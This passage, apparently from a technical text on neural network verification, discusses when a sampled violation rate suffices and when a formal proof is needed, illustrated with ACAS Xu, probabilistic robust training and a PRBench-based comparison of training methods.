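The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on how the analyst groups the outputs. Reading a stop sign as a yield sign is more dangerous than the reverse, but grouping the signs together treats both mistakes alike. The researchers suggest that the robot could slow down and stop for any sign in the group, which would remove the danger but cause some unnecessary stops.

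### Unreachable regions and missing hazards

A large violation rate can be harmless if the violating inputs never occur. Suppose a property for a robot arm covers joint angles from 0 to 180 degrees, but a metal stop prevents the joint from passing 90. A network that violates the property at exactly the angles above 90 has a violation rate of 50% but never violates it in use. This reasoning is only as reliable as whatever keeps the system away from the violating inputs. A metal stop is more dependable than the controller's usual behaviour, which a disturbance or retraining could change.

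The opposite mistake, assuming that a network is safe because it satisfies the property, is more dangerous. Neither a violation rate of zero nor a proof covers hazards that the property leaves out. For ACAS Xu, φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. A network that always gave "clear of conflict" the best score would satisfy φ2 on every input, and a verifier would correctly return UNSAT, but the network would never tell an aircraft to turn, even just before a collision.

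### When a rate is enough and when only zero will do

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue for tolerating a small violation rate. They count a network as robust at an input if at most a chosen share ρ of the allowed changes to that input cause a mistake. Adversarial training, the usual alternative, trains the network on the worst change an attack can find. Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes account for much of its downside, including lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. They also prove that, for some high-dimensional problems, their form of robustness does not reduce accuracy, whereas worst-case robustness does.

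The *PRBench* results support part of this argument. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random changes more than methods designed for that purpose. However, they measure this robustness only on images that the network classified correctly before the change, so a network doesn't lose points there for errors on unaltered images. Multiplying their scores by each network's accuracy gives shares of all test images. In this table, the small changes are at most 0.03 per colour value and the larger ones at most 0.12:

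| Training | Correct when unaltered | Also robust to at least 99% of small random changes | Correct before and after a larger random change | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 85.2% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 89.4% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 82.2% | 79.5% | 46.3% |

Noise training performs best against small random changes and adversarial training performs worst, but adversarial training is clearly better against larger changes or deliberate attacks. The best method therefore depends on the changes a developer expects. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) likewise finds that robustness measures often disagree, and that probabilistic measures can overestimate robustness.

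Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to combine the two approaches. Their method searches for damaging changes but gives less weight to the most extreme ones, as measured by the network's loss, a score for how wrong its answer is. Written out, their guarantee is Markov's inequality:

violation probability ≤ average loss under random changes / smallest loss on any misclassified input

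For the usual cross-entropy loss, the smallest loss on a misclassified input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss below 0.0007 would therefore guarantee a violation probability below about 0.1%. In the exact version of the method, the weights cancel the effect of the search, so the objective is the same as for training on random noise. The reported improvements against random changes are consistent, but this bound on the probability gives no protection against an attacker.

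A violation rate is the right evidence when inputs arise by chance, the developer can sample from their distribution, and the system can tolerate the expected number of violations. A warehouse robot that drops one soft parcel in 100,000 may be acceptable, and a proof that it never drops one would be hard to obtain and add little value. A rate is also enough to rank imperfect networks.

The case for proving that no input violates the property is strongest when somebody gains from causing a violation, because an attacker needs only one. A proof is also necessary when another argument relies on the property holding everywhere, as the safety certificates for controllers do. When a single violation would be irreversible, a small violation rate can be enough only if it is still small after being multiplied by the number of decisions the system will ever make. Sampling can sometimes show this for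 a small network, but a proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs.

Proving that a large image classifier satisfies a property over a useful region is often infeasible. A developer can instead report the violation rate and the results of the strongest available attacks. If even one violation would be unacceptable, the system needs a safeguard that doesn't rely on the network, such as a physical limit on speed or force.
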